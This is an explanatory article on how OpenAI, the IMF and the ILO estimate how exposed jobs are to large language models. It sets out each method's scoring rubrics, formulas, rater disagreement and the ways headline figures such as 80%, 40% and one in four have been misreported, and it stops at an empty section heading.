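# Occupational exposure to large language models: the OpenAI, IMF and ILO estimates

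## What exposure means and how OpenAI's researchers scored US jobs

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text and computer code. To estimate how much work they could affect, economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a letter or inspecting a machine. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane formalised this approach in 2003, arguing that computers replace people in routine tasks and help them in analytical and interpersonal ones. For US occupations, economists take the lists of tasks from O\*NET, a government database that also covers each occupation's abilities and working conditions.

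Exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's work. A high score is equally compatible with displacement, in which people lose jobs or paid work because AI does what they did, and augmentation, in which AI helps workers who stay in charge of their jobs.

Three estimates of exposure dominate public debate. In the OpenAI paper *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers "could have at least 10% of their work tasks affected" by LLMs, and that about 19% "may see at least 50% of their tasks impacted". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that almost 40% of jobs worldwide were exposed. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, estimated that one worker in four was exposed. Each organization defines exposure differently, but none uses the term to mean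 job loss. Other researchers still build on the scores behind OpenAI's estimate.

### From task lists to three scores

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin did the study at OpenAI with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. They started from a version of the O\*NET database with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. It also has 2,087 "detailed work activities", broader descriptions that several occupations can share. For example, carrying out sales and other financial transactions covers both a casino cashier who cashes a customer's check and an online merchant who e-mails a confirmation of shipment.

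For each item, a rater had to decide whether access to an LLM would cut the time the work takes by at least half, at equal quality. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They set it high partly because they expected real savings to fall short of what raters imagined. The instructions described a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing of the past year unless the user supplied it. Raters then chose among three labels:

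- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or lowers the quality. Repairing equipment after an inspection is E0, because most of the task needs hands.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone halves the time. Translating a text or summarising a medium-length document is E1.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but a product built on top of it could halve the time. Prescribing an antihistamine is E2, since a model can draft the prescription and the case notes while a doctor still has to decide.

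A separate label for tasks that need image tools existed during the rating, and the researchers folded it into E2 for every calculation.

E2 is by far the most speculative of these labels. Raters could apply it whenever it was "easy to imagine additional software" that would save enough time, so they were guessing about products that mostly did not exist in early 2023. In one worked example from the instructions, negotiating a contract counts as E2 because each party could transcribe its point of view and let a model resolve the dispute, with the caveat that many people would first have to accept the new tools.

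People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both did the labelling. The researchers labelled the activities that clearly need physical work. Contractors who had earlier reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the other activities and a subset of the tasks. GPT-4 labelled each task paired with its occupation, using a prompt the researchers had adjusted so that its answers agreed better with a set of human labels.

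To get from tasks to an occupation, they took the share of its tasks with each label and combined the shares in three ways:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. Beta gives half weight to tasks that need added software, because someone still has to invest in building it. In most of the calculations, tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" count twice as much as "supplemental" ones.

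An invented job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which one is E1, four are E2 and five are E0. Its alpha is 0.1, meaning a chatbot alone could halve the time on one task in ten. Its zeta is 0.5, meaning chatbots and all imaginable software could do so on five in ten. Its beta is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Beta gives E2 tasks half weight, so this score doesn't correspond to a count of tasks.

The 80% and 19% figures both rest on beta. "At least 10% of their work tasks" therefore means a beta of at least 0.1, which a ten-task job reaches with one E1 task, or with two E2 tasks and no E1 tasks. Since the three shares add up to one, beta exceeds 0.5 exactly when a job has more E1 tasks than E0 tasks, regardless of how many E2 tasks it has. A job made up entirely of E2 tasks has a beta of exactly 0.5. Beta doesn't account for how much time each task takes, so a task that fills every morning carries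 the same weight as one that comes up once a month if O\*NET classes both as core. Everyone in an occupation also gets the same score, whatever tasks they personally do.

The other two scores show how much the result depends on the half credit. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers have more than half their tasks exposed under alpha, and up to 49% do under zeta. In 2024, the researchers published a shorter version of *GPTs are GPTs* in *Science*, with an abstract that left out the 80% and 19% figures and gave the ends of the range instead. It reported that about 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by LLMs with simple interfaces, and just over 46% do when current and likely future software is included. That summary is more candid, but the 80% figure is still better known.

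In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used the published GPT-4 labels to count the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, varying the credit for E2 tasks from none to full. The count is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million (27.7% of workers) with the standard half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that data cannot determine the right weight, because it is a judgement about how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. This seems right for any single date, but some tasks stop depending on the weight once the software exists. The 2023 instructions gave searching the web and summarising documents longer than 2,000 words as examples of added software. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues wrote for 2026 treats web browsing as part of an ordinary chatbot, so tasks that needed it can move from E2 to E1.

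### Which jobs score high

Exposure on all three scores tends to rise with pay, although many low-wage occupations score high and many high-wage ones score low. Eloundou and colleagues note that this contrasts with a similar earlier assessment of machine learning in general. Older research on automation had also found that routine, repetitive work was at the greatest risk of displacement.

The same pattern appears in O\*NET's five Job Zones, which group occupations by the education, experience and training they require. The scores below are the averages from the human ratings.

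| Job Zone | Preparation | Example | Alpha | Beta | Zeta | Workers in occupations with beta above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 3 months | dishwashers | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 to 12 months | customer service representatives | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 6.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 2 years | electricians | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2 to 4 years | database administrators | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 34.5% |
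| 5 | 4 years or more | lawyers | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 26.5% |

Exposure stops rising at the fourth job zone, where a bachelor's degree is typical. Survey researchers (84%), writers and authors (82.5%) and interpreters and translators (82%) had some of the highest human-rated betas. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Scores were higher for occupations that depend on programming and writing and lower for those that depend on science and critical thinking.

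A few results look strange, such as the fairly high exposure of barbers. The researchers attribute this to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Booking appointments and keeping accounts can raise the average for someone who spends the day cutting hair. But when the researchers reran one set of analyses with O\*NET's importance ratings, the overall findings did not change significantly.

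### Disagreement between the raters

If exposure is a real property of a task, a careful person and a capable model should mostly identify the same tasks as exposed. For direct exposure (E1), the human raters and GPT-4 did not. Their labels agreed on 81% of tasks for alpha, but each side labelled only about 15% of tasks E1, and two raters assigning the label at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels, which corrects for this, was 0.22. The published figures imply that both sides chose E1 for about 5% of tasks, so each side rejected roughly two-thirds of the tasks the other had labelled E1.

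The correlation was higher for beta, at 0.59, and for zeta, at 0.65. Raters agreed more on whether AI could ever help with a task than on whether a chatbot alone was enough. GPT-4's alpha labels also varied with the wording of the prompt, correlating at 0.61 between two versions. Averaging over an occupation's tasks hides much of this disagreement, and Eloundou and colleagues report a high degree of agreement between people and GPT-4 at that level. The extremes still differ considerably, with people rating 15 occupations as fully exposed on zeta and GPT-4 rating 86.

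The human labels are a doubtful standard. The raters knew language models well but did not come from the range of occupations they judged. The researchers acknowledge that good labels would need people who do the work or know it in depth. Most raters also did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, so the casino cashier and the online merchant got the same label for financial transactions. Humans and GPT-4 both tended to have trouble labelling tasks, such as meetings, that could be handed over only if several people changed their habits. They also had trouble with tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement and tasks that existing software already handles.

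Even with perfect raters, the method would have a deeper problem, because it assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues doubt this themselves, since a list may leave out tacit skills and some tasks depend on earlier ones. They write that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how most work gets done, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated", a caveat that few people who cite the 80% figure repeat.

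Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, identify several more limits that come from O\*NET itself. It describes American workplaces in English, so applying the scores abroad means matching US occupations to a foreign classification, which loses or distorts some of them. It has no separate category for data workers, who prepare and label the material used to train AI systems. O\*NET's editors have also re-rated, dropped and added tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but the published scores still reflect the old task lists and the models of spring 2023.

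### What newer ratings found

Updating the scores by running the same test with a newer model gives results that depend heavily on which model is used. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and tasks. Mean exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across the models, and agreement on the labels fell as low as 57%. In *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study by Yin's own university, Northwestern, Yin adds that one model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51% there. Claude rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini ranks them much lower.

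The three models came from the same generation and assessed the same described system, so the gap must come from how each model applies the rubric rather than from a real difference in what AI can do. The original researchers had tuned their prompt to GPT-4, and another model may apply a different threshold when given the same wording. Yin and colleagues call the approach circular because the technology under study is also the measuring instrument, and they warn against updating old scores by rerunning the old rubric. Lund and colleagues found the most disagreement for supervisors and for occupations that mix physical and mental work. Judgement and relationships matter in these jobs, which task lists describe least fully.

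Mouchel and colleagues changed the procedure more thoroughly. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and wrote a rubric for the AI systems of 2026. In the main version, each model also received recent news and research about the task, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to break the task into steps and identify the one that takes most of the time. Six of the seven models assigned E1 to more tasks than GPT-4 had. All seven assigned exposure that depends on added software or image tools to far fewer tasks, between 12% and 24%, compared with 41% for GPT-4.

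The extra material alone cut the number of workers in occupations rated above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, based on the average ratings of the same seven models using the same rubric. Scores for single occupations can also change a lot. In a version that the researchers adjusted to match records of AI use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Nobody with experience of the occupations has checked these newer labels, so they can't be assumed to be more accurate than GPT-4's. But they make it hard to assume that any one count of exposed workers has only a small error.

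The instability may come partly from this particular rubric. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had three recent models score O\*NET tasks on a different measure, the feasibility of training AI to do them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. Occupation scores from the three models correlated at 0.965 or more. The paper's rubric has eight narrower judgements, such as whether a computer can check the result and whether software can simulate the setting. It also gives a score of zero to every task that needs a physical body, a rule that different models can easily apply in the same way.

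Across all tasks, the reinforcement-learning index correlates with GPT-4's beta at 0.912, but the correlation dropped to 0.379 once Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks. With the human-rated beta, it fell from 0.854 to −0.102. Most of the agreement therefore comes from low scores on both measures for physical tasks, such as laying stone and washing dishes, that a language model can't do. The two measures rank occupations quite differently when only desk tasks are included. They need not agree there, since saving a writer time is different from training a model to write well unaided. But the high correlation across all tasks is weak evidence that beta can distinguish between office jobs. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* similarly argues that scores of this type largely capture how much of a job is cognitive work.

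Another way to check beta is to compare it with records of what people use AI for. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) introduced a score called observed exposure, which draws on use of the company's model Claude. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between observed exposure and beta across 756 occupations. Part of this correlation is built in, because a task earns a positive observed exposure score only if it appears at least 100 times in the usage data and has a beta of 0.5 or more, which means that GPT-4 labelled it E1 or E2 in 2023. A task labelled E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it.

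Anthropic also published a comparison that avoids this filter, and it supports the 2023 labels. Tasks labelled E1 account for 68% of Claude usage and E0 tasks for just 3%, although GPT-4 put only 13.5% of tasks in E1. Claude's users do a lot of programming and other computer work, and Yin and Ogut (2026) stress in *Who Uses AI?* that the people in such logs are not a representative sample of the workforce. Even so, the makeup of Claude's user base is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

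The labels do less well at separating one exposed task from another. In a set of tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E1 or E2, Mouchel and colleagues found that beta ranks a task with recorded Claude use above a task without it 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is consistent with the heavy use of E1 tasks, because a few very popular tasks can make up most of the traffic.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers directly about their use of AI, so their data are not limited to one company's customers. Their nationally representative US survey links each person's use to a detailed occupation and its tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and between tasks, but far from all of them. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used AI at all, and occupation-level scores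 cannot capture such differences between people in the same job.

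## How the IMF reached 40% of jobs worldwide

The IMF's 40% comes from *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), which used an existing index of how far AI overlaps with the abilities each occupation needs. The paper classed every occupation above the median as highly exposed and counted the share of workers in those occupations. Unlike OpenAI's method, this did not involve rating tasks or judging how much time AI could save. *Gen-AI* then used a second score, complementarity, to divide the exposed jobs into those where AI is more likely to help workers and those where it is more likely to replace them. The paper is a staff note, which presents its authors' views and not necessarily the IMF's, but the IMF's managing director has quoted its figures ever since.

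### An index of abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built the index, called AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), from ten applications of AI:

- language: reading comprehension, language modelling, translation and speech recognition
- images: image recognition, image generation and answering questions about pictures
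- games: abstract strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games
- music: recognising instrumental tracks

The paper that supplied the IMF's exposure measure came out in May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT. So the 40% is not an estimate of exposure to generative AI, let alone to language models, despite the IMF paper's title, *Gen-AI*.

O\*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and manual dexterity. Felten and colleagues surveyed gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform about how closely each application relates to each ability, and turned the answers into scores from 0 to 1. Oral comprehension, for example, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. The ten scores for an ability add up to its exposure. An occupation's index is a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

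AIOE = Σ (ability exposure × prevalence × importance) ÷ Σ (prevalence × importance)

Prevalence and importance are O\*NET's ratings of how much an occupation uses an ability and how much the ability matters there. Dividing by the total weight stops jobs from scoring high just because they need many abilities. Surgeons rank third before the division but 387th after it, near the middle, because they also rely on many physical abilities. Physicists, who rely mostly on cognitive abilities, drop from fourth to 61st. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, and dancers have the lowest.

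The final scores are relative, with an average of zero, so they show only whether one occupation is more exposed than another. The formula also does not account for how good AI is. For example, better translation software does not change how closely translation relates to oral comprehension.

The index weights all ten applications equally, so recognising music counts as much as modelling language. Felten and colleagues nevertheless found largely consistent scores with other sets of applications, because all ten relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities. But if almost any list of applications gives the same ranking, the index may measure little that is specific to AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* makes this criticism of both the index and OpenAI's scores.

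### Which exposed jobs AI might help

Complementarity comes from an IMF working paper. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, reasoned that people will keep some decisions in human hands even where AI could make them. AI can analyse legal texts, for instance, but few societies would let it give court rulings unsupervised. To capture this, the researchers chose 11 of the 57 working conditions that O\*NET records and added its Job Zones, the five levels of preparation. They grouped these into six components:

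- communication: face-to-face discussions and public speaking
- responsibility: for outcomes and for other people's health and safety
- physical conditions: outdoor work and physical closeness to others
- criticality: the consequences of errors, and the freedom and frequency of decisions
- routine: how little of the job machines already do, and how unstructured the work is
- skills: the Job Zone

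The average of the six components, on a scale from 0 to 1, is an occupation's complementarity, θ. It runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. The adjusted exposure score is

C-AIOE = AIOE × (1 − (θ − θ<sub>min</sub>))

where θ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest value, 0.31. (The annex to the 2024 note prints this formula with a bracket missing.) Hand cutters keep all their exposure, while oral surgeons lose 47% of theirs.

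Lawyers and telemarketers have similar exposure before the adjustment, but lawyers have much higher complementarity. Telemarketers' complementarity is very low because AI could easily take over much of their work, such as describing products and recording customers' details. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both have an exposure of 0.8 and that θ is 0.70 for lawyers and 0.45 for telemarketers. The adjusted scores are then about 0.49 for lawyers and 0.69 for telemarketers.

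The researchers acknowledge that they chose the working conditions using their own judgement. Their statistical checks indicate that the six components measure different things, but do not show that workers in high-θ jobs gain more from AI. One component is the preparation a job requires, so the paper's finding that AI is more likely to complement educated workers follows partly from how the score is constructed.

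Pizzinelli and colleagues expect the protection to weaken if people come to trust AI with more decisions, and they offer a version of the formula that gives complementarity less weight. The protection could also differ between countries. Cazzaniga and colleagues suggest that AI medical consultations may look attractive in low-income countries where trained doctors are scarce.

None of this affects the 40% figure, which uses the unadjusted index. θ only divides the exposed jobs into two groups.

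### The median as the cut-off

The IMF's researchers divided both scores into "low" and "high" at the median, because neither has a natural cutoff. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed by definition. If every occupation employed the same number of people, 50% of workers in every country would count as highly exposed, regardless of what AI could do. The global figure is 40% because somewhat more of the world's workers are in the less exposed half, which includes most farming and manual jobs.

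With the index as it stands, progress in AI can't change this figure. Only a shift in the mix of jobs can, for example when farm workers take office jobs. If AI became twice as relevant to every occupation, the median would also double, and the same occupations would remain above it. Rebuilding the index around current AI could change the order of the occupations, but half would still be above the new median. By contrast, OpenAI's rubric uses a fixed test, whether AI halves the time a task takes, so more tasks can pass it as models improve.

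Pizzinelli and colleagues had warned that the index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, and that attempting one would not be prudent. Three months later, all five co-wrote the note that published such a figure, with three others. The body of the note explains that its measures are relative, but the executive summary gives the 40% without that caveat.

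In the 2023 paper, the share of workers counted as highly exposed depends heavily on the cut-off. With the cut-off at the median, the share is almost 70% in the UK, about 60% in the US and 41% in Brazil. Counting only the most exposed fifth of occupations reduces these shares to about 40%, almost 30% and less than 15%. The order of the three countries is the same in both cases, so the comparison between countries is more reliable than any of the percentages.

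Occupations near the median can also be classified as either high or low exposure. The 2024 note lists surgeons, lawyers and judges as examples of high exposure and high complementarity. But the 2023 paper puts surgeons in the low-exposure group, and Felten and colleagues ranked them at the 52nd percentile for exposure.

### From occupations to countries

To count workers, the researchers mapped scores for US occupations to ISCO-08, the ILO's international classification of occupations, and applied them to the ILO's employment data. They report covering 142 countries, although the note's annex lists only 125 for the chart behind the headline figure. They used broad occupation groups for the worldwide estimate (72, by their count) and 436 narrower ones for five countries with detailed surveys. The broad groups probably hide more of the variation in complementarity than in exposure, since the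 researchers found that complementarity varies more within major occupational groups than between them.

The IMF weights its averages across countries by working-age population rather than by number of jobs. This makes "40% of jobs" slightly loose, because a country where few adults work counts for more than its share of the world's jobs.

| Country group | Highly exposed | High complementarity | Low complementarity | Range of highly exposed shares |
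|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60% | 27% | 33% | 46–78% |
| Emerging markets | 40% | 16% | 24% | 24–54% |
| Low-income countries | 26% | 8% | 18% | 4–46% |

The usual summary, that AI might help about half of exposed jobs and harm the other half, fits advanced economies best. Low-complementarity jobs, which AI is more likely to replace, make up 55% of exposed employment there, 60% in emerging markets and 69% in low-income countries, although a smaller share of all jobs is exposed in poorer countries.

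Richer countries have higher exposure because more of their people work in offices. Professionals make up nearly 30% of workers in the UK but under 10% in India, where more than 30% work in agriculture. Clerical workers, the typical case of high exposure and low complementarity, are also more common in rich countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that the full complementarity adjustment almost closes the gap between the two advanced economies they studied and Brazil, Colombia and South Africa, but not the gap with India. With half the adjustment, substantial gaps remain.

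The method can't detect any other reason for a gap, because it gives an occupation the same score everywhere. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025) instead measured the tasks workers do in each country. Exposure was about 0.8 standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income countries, largely because people in the same occupation do different work. If so, the IMF's comparison probably understates the difference between rich and poor countries.

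Exposure also varies within countries. In the US, 68% of women and 51% of men work in highly exposed occupations. In most of the six countries studied, about 90% of workers with a college degree do too. By these scores, the jobs at risk (low complementarity) are spread fairly evenly across the income scale, while the jobs likely to benefit (high complementarity) are concentrated near the top.

Cazzaniga and colleagues hold the size of each sector and the tasks of each occupation fixed, so they consider their count more relevant to the short and medium term. They acknowledge that it leaves out the cost and speed of adoption, trade between countries, and the combination of AI with robots. They also warn that workers in a high-complementarity occupation could still lose their jobs if they lack the skills to use AI, and that higher productivity could even reduce demand for the occupation as a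 whole.

### From "exposed" to "affected"

The wording began to shift on the day the note came out. In *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024), the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, wrote that almost 40% of global employment "is exposed to AI", but that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies "may be impacted". The IMF made a stronger claim in the article's subtitle, that AI "will affect almost 40 percent of jobs around the world". Two days later, The Nation Thailand used that claim in its headline, *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide* (2024).

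In the note, an "exposed" occupation is one that scores above the median on an index of abilities. This is a comparison between occupations, not a forecast of how many jobs AI will change. Saying that AI "will affect" 40% of jobs can mislead readers into thinking that something will happen to every one of those jobs and that the other 60% are safe, although an occupation just below the median is hardly less exposed than one just above it.

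Georgieva was still using the figures at the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026. She called AI's effect on work "a slow-moving tsunami" (The Irish Times, *'A slow-moving tsunami'*, 2026). Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI jobs tsunami* (2026) reported that the IMF warns 40% of jobs "will be affected". The headline of a report from the Nigerian newspaper Daily Trust, republished by allAfrica (2026), applies the 60% figure to jobs worldwide, but the text correctly applies it to advanced economies.

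Georgieva (2026) was more careful in an article published that week, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writing that roughly 40% of jobs are "exposed" and that the share rises to about 60% in advanced economies. The article links the 40% to the January 2024 note. Although AI had improved greatly since then, the figure had not changed because it came from the same calculation.

One figure did change. Daily Trust reported that Georgieva put the share in low-income countries at 23%, compared with 26% in the note. The IMF does not appear to have published a newer estimate, so the difference could be a slip or an unpublished update. Daily Trust also reported that Georgieva attributed the lower exposure of poorer countries to slower adoption of AI. That can't explain the 2024 figures, which contain no data on adoption and differ between countries only because people do different jobs.

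## How the ILO scores jobs for generative AI

The ILO's researchers score tasks, as OpenAI's did, but take them from the ILO's international classification of occupations, ISCO-08. Many countries use ISCO-08 in their labour surveys, so the researchers don't have to match American occupations to those in other countries. Unlike the IMF's index, the scores cover only generative AI.

*Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025) is the journal version of ILO Working Paper 96, which came out in August 2023. The researchers gave GPT-4 the 3,123 tasks in ISCO-08 one at a time. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 1 for "potential automation of this task with GPT technology", with a short justification. For primary school teachers, preparing lesson plans scored 0.60 and keeping discipline in the classroom scored 0.15.

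The prompt did not define the scale or give a fixed test like the one in OpenAI's rubric, so the meaning of a score such as 0.60 was left to GPT-4. To check consistency, Gmyrek and colleagues had GPT-4 score each of five tasks 100 times, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.05. This shows that GPT-4's scores were repeatable, which is a weak test given how much later models' scores differed from one another on OpenAI's rubric. Some scores look odd, such as the 0.80 for addressing envelopes by hand, the same as for translating a text.

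The wording of the tasks also affected the scores. GPT-4 wrote its own list of ten tasks for each occupation, and these generally scored higher than the official ones. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4's more generic descriptions, and they used the official tasks for their results.

### Average and spread

An occupation's exposure is the simple average of its task scores, with every task counting equally. To judge what exposure might mean for the worker, the researchers also used the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. They defined two groups:

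automation potential: mean > 0.6 and mean − SD > 0.5

augmentation potential: mean < 0.4 and mean + SD > 0.5

If almost all of a job's tasks score high, AI leaves little for a person to do. If most score low and a few score high, AI can take over those few while the worker keeps the rest.

Suppose two jobs have four tasks each and the same mean score, 0.35. The first job's tasks score 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40. The SD is about 0.04, so the mean plus SD is about 0.39 and the job counts as not affected. The second job's tasks score 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60. The SD is 0.25, so the mean plus SD is 0.60 and the job has augmentation potential.

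A wide spread has the opposite effect on jobs with a high mean, where it can rule out automation potential. A job with scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70 has automation potential, but one with scores of 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90 does not, although both average 0.65. Spread alone cannot move a job from augmentation to automation, because augmentation requires a mean below 0.4 and automation requires one above 0.6.

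Many jobs fell between the two groups. Gmyrek and colleagues called them "the big unknown" and estimated that they employed 553 million people, or 16.2% of the world's workers, which is more than either group.

In high-income countries, 5.5% of jobs had automation potential and 13.4% had augmentation potential. The shares in low-income countries were 0.4% and 10.4%. Worldwide, 3.7% of women's jobs and 1.4% of men's had automation potential. UN News reported the study under the headline *AI tools like ChatGPT likely to complement jobs, not destroy them* (2023). More jobs did have augmentation potential than automation potential, but that comparison leaves out the jobs in the study's "big unknown" category.

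### The 2025 revision

In May 2025 the ILO and Poland's National Research Institute (NASK) published a new index in Working Paper 140. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) write in *Disruption without Dividend?* that the index uses nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's national classification of occupations, a survey of 1,640 workers, expert review and generative AI models. Harrington writes in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that it draws on more than 50,000 human assessments.

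That would have been fewer than two assessments per task if people had rated every task, so the researchers used AI models to extend the human scores to other tasks. The resulting international scores cover 3,265 tasks in 427 of the 436 ISCO-08 occupations, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026). The scores are now based on human judgement, which is an improvement on using GPT-4 alone, but they still record what people think AI could do rather than measurements of AI doing the tasks.

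The new index replaced the 2023 groups, including the "big unknown", with six categories. The ILO calls the top four gradients and counts an occupation as exposed if it falls into one of them. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* defines the gradients as follows.

| Category | Average score | Spread of task scores | What the job looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | low | low | AI could do little of most tasks |
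| Minimal exposure | low | moderate | some tasks have moderate automation potential |
| Gradient 1 | low | high | some tasks have high potential, but most of the job does not |
| Gradient 2 | moderate | high | a mix of exposed and unexposed tasks |
| Gradient 3 | above moderate | high | many exposed tasks, with some much less exposed |
| Gradient 4 | highest | low | most tasks have high potential |

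Psychologists and public relations specialists are in the first two gradients, accountants and software developers in the third, and payroll and data entry clerks in the fourth.

About 25% of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, which is the source of the "one in four" figure. About 17% are in gradients 1 and 2, where jobs have low average scores. Only 3.3% are in gradient 4, according to *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025), a summary on an EU website.

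Clerical jobs remained the most exposed in 2025. The main change was a rise in scores for highly digital jobs in media, software and finance. In *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*, its announcement of the index, the ILO attributes this rise to the growing abilities of generative AI. That is plausible, but the ILO also changed the task list and the raters, so some of the rise could come from the new method.

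### Differences by income and sex

The share of workers in exposed occupations rises with national income, from 11% in low-income countries to 20% in lower-middle-income, 25% in upper-middle-income and 34% in high-income countries. As in the IMF's estimates, these differences reflect only the mix of jobs. The share of jobs in gradients 3 and 4 varies much more than the share in gradients 1 and 2, because clerical and professional jobs are more common in rich countries.

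In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs are in gradient 4, compared with 3.5% of men's. Men and women in the same occupation get the same score, so the gap comes entirely from differences in the occupations they hold. Women hold a disproportionate share of clerical jobs, which make up much of gradient 4. In the 2023 study, 24% of clerical tasks scored above 0.75 and another 58% between 0.5 and 0.75. No other major group of occupations had more than 4% of its tasks above 0.75.

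A later ILO brief compared occupations instead of workers and found that 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed, against 16% of male-dominated ones, according to Diversity UK's *Women face greater risks from generative AI, warns ILO report* (2026).

Fewer women in poor countries have clerical jobs, but AI could still affect their prospects. Clerical employment has typically grown as countries became richer, and it has helped bring women into paid work. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that if AI does this work, many such jobs may never be created in developing countries. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler call this a "white-collar bypass" and add that it would remove a common first job for young people.

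### Transformation or replacement

The ILO concludes that generative AI is more likely to transform jobs than to replace them, because nearly all occupations include some tasks that need a person. There is some evidence that variation in exposure between tasks matters in the way the method assumes. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler cite a 2025 study of US data by Hampole and colleagues, which found that demand for labour fell as the average exposure of workers' tasks rose, but increased as exposure varied more between tasks.

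The conclusion still depends on AI remaining poor at the tasks it did poorly when the ILO scored them. The invented job with scores of 0.40, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.90 was in the big unknown. If AI improved at the two lower-scoring tasks until each scored 0.75, the job's mean would rise to about 0.83 and its SD would fall to about 0.08. It would then have automation potential under the 2023 definition, although the job itself would not have changed. In the 2025 scheme, the same progress would push it towards gradient 4. The higher scores for software and finance jobs may be an early example of this.

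The ILO describes its estimates as an "upper threshold" for the share of jobs that AI could affect if employers fully adopted it. The term makes sense because high costs, poor infrastructure and a lack of digital skills slow adoption. But the estimates don't account for improvements in AI, so the threshold applies only to the technology that people had in mind when they scored the jobs.

The share of jobs considered at risk of automation also depends on which gradients researchers count. Gradient 4 alone covers 3.3% of the world's jobs. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler count gradients 3 and 4 together as facing higher automation risk, which gives about 8%. Even if every occupation keeps some human tasks, employers may need fewer people to do them, and task scores can't measure that.

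### Southeast Asia in 2026

In July 2026 the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* applied the index to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It estimates that nearly 80 million workers, 22.9% of the total, are in exposed occupations. Of all workers, 3.3% (11.7 million) are in gradient 4 and 9.1% are in gradient 1. About 67% are in occupations with no exposure.

Singapore has the highest exposure, at 42.2%. The Philippines, where call centres and other outsourced office services are a major industry, is second at 28.1%. Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand are all between 20% and 22%. Across the region, 4.8% of women and 2.3% of men work in gradient 4 occupations.

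The number of exposed workers rose from about 66 million in 2017 to 80 million in 2025. Because the ILO used the same scores for every year, the increase reflects growth in these occupations rather than advances in AI. It is also hard to interpret as a sign of harm because more people had these jobs, although the ILO found weaker trends among young workers in some countries.

The report also compares exposure with actual use, which it measures from one week of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in February 2026. In the ASEAN countries with enough data, computing tasks made up the largest share of use, followed by education. Office and administrative tasks made up a relatively small share, although clerical jobs have the highest exposure scores. One company's users may not be typical, but the contrast suggests that the index is a poor guide to where people adopt AI first.

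### The same job in a poorer country

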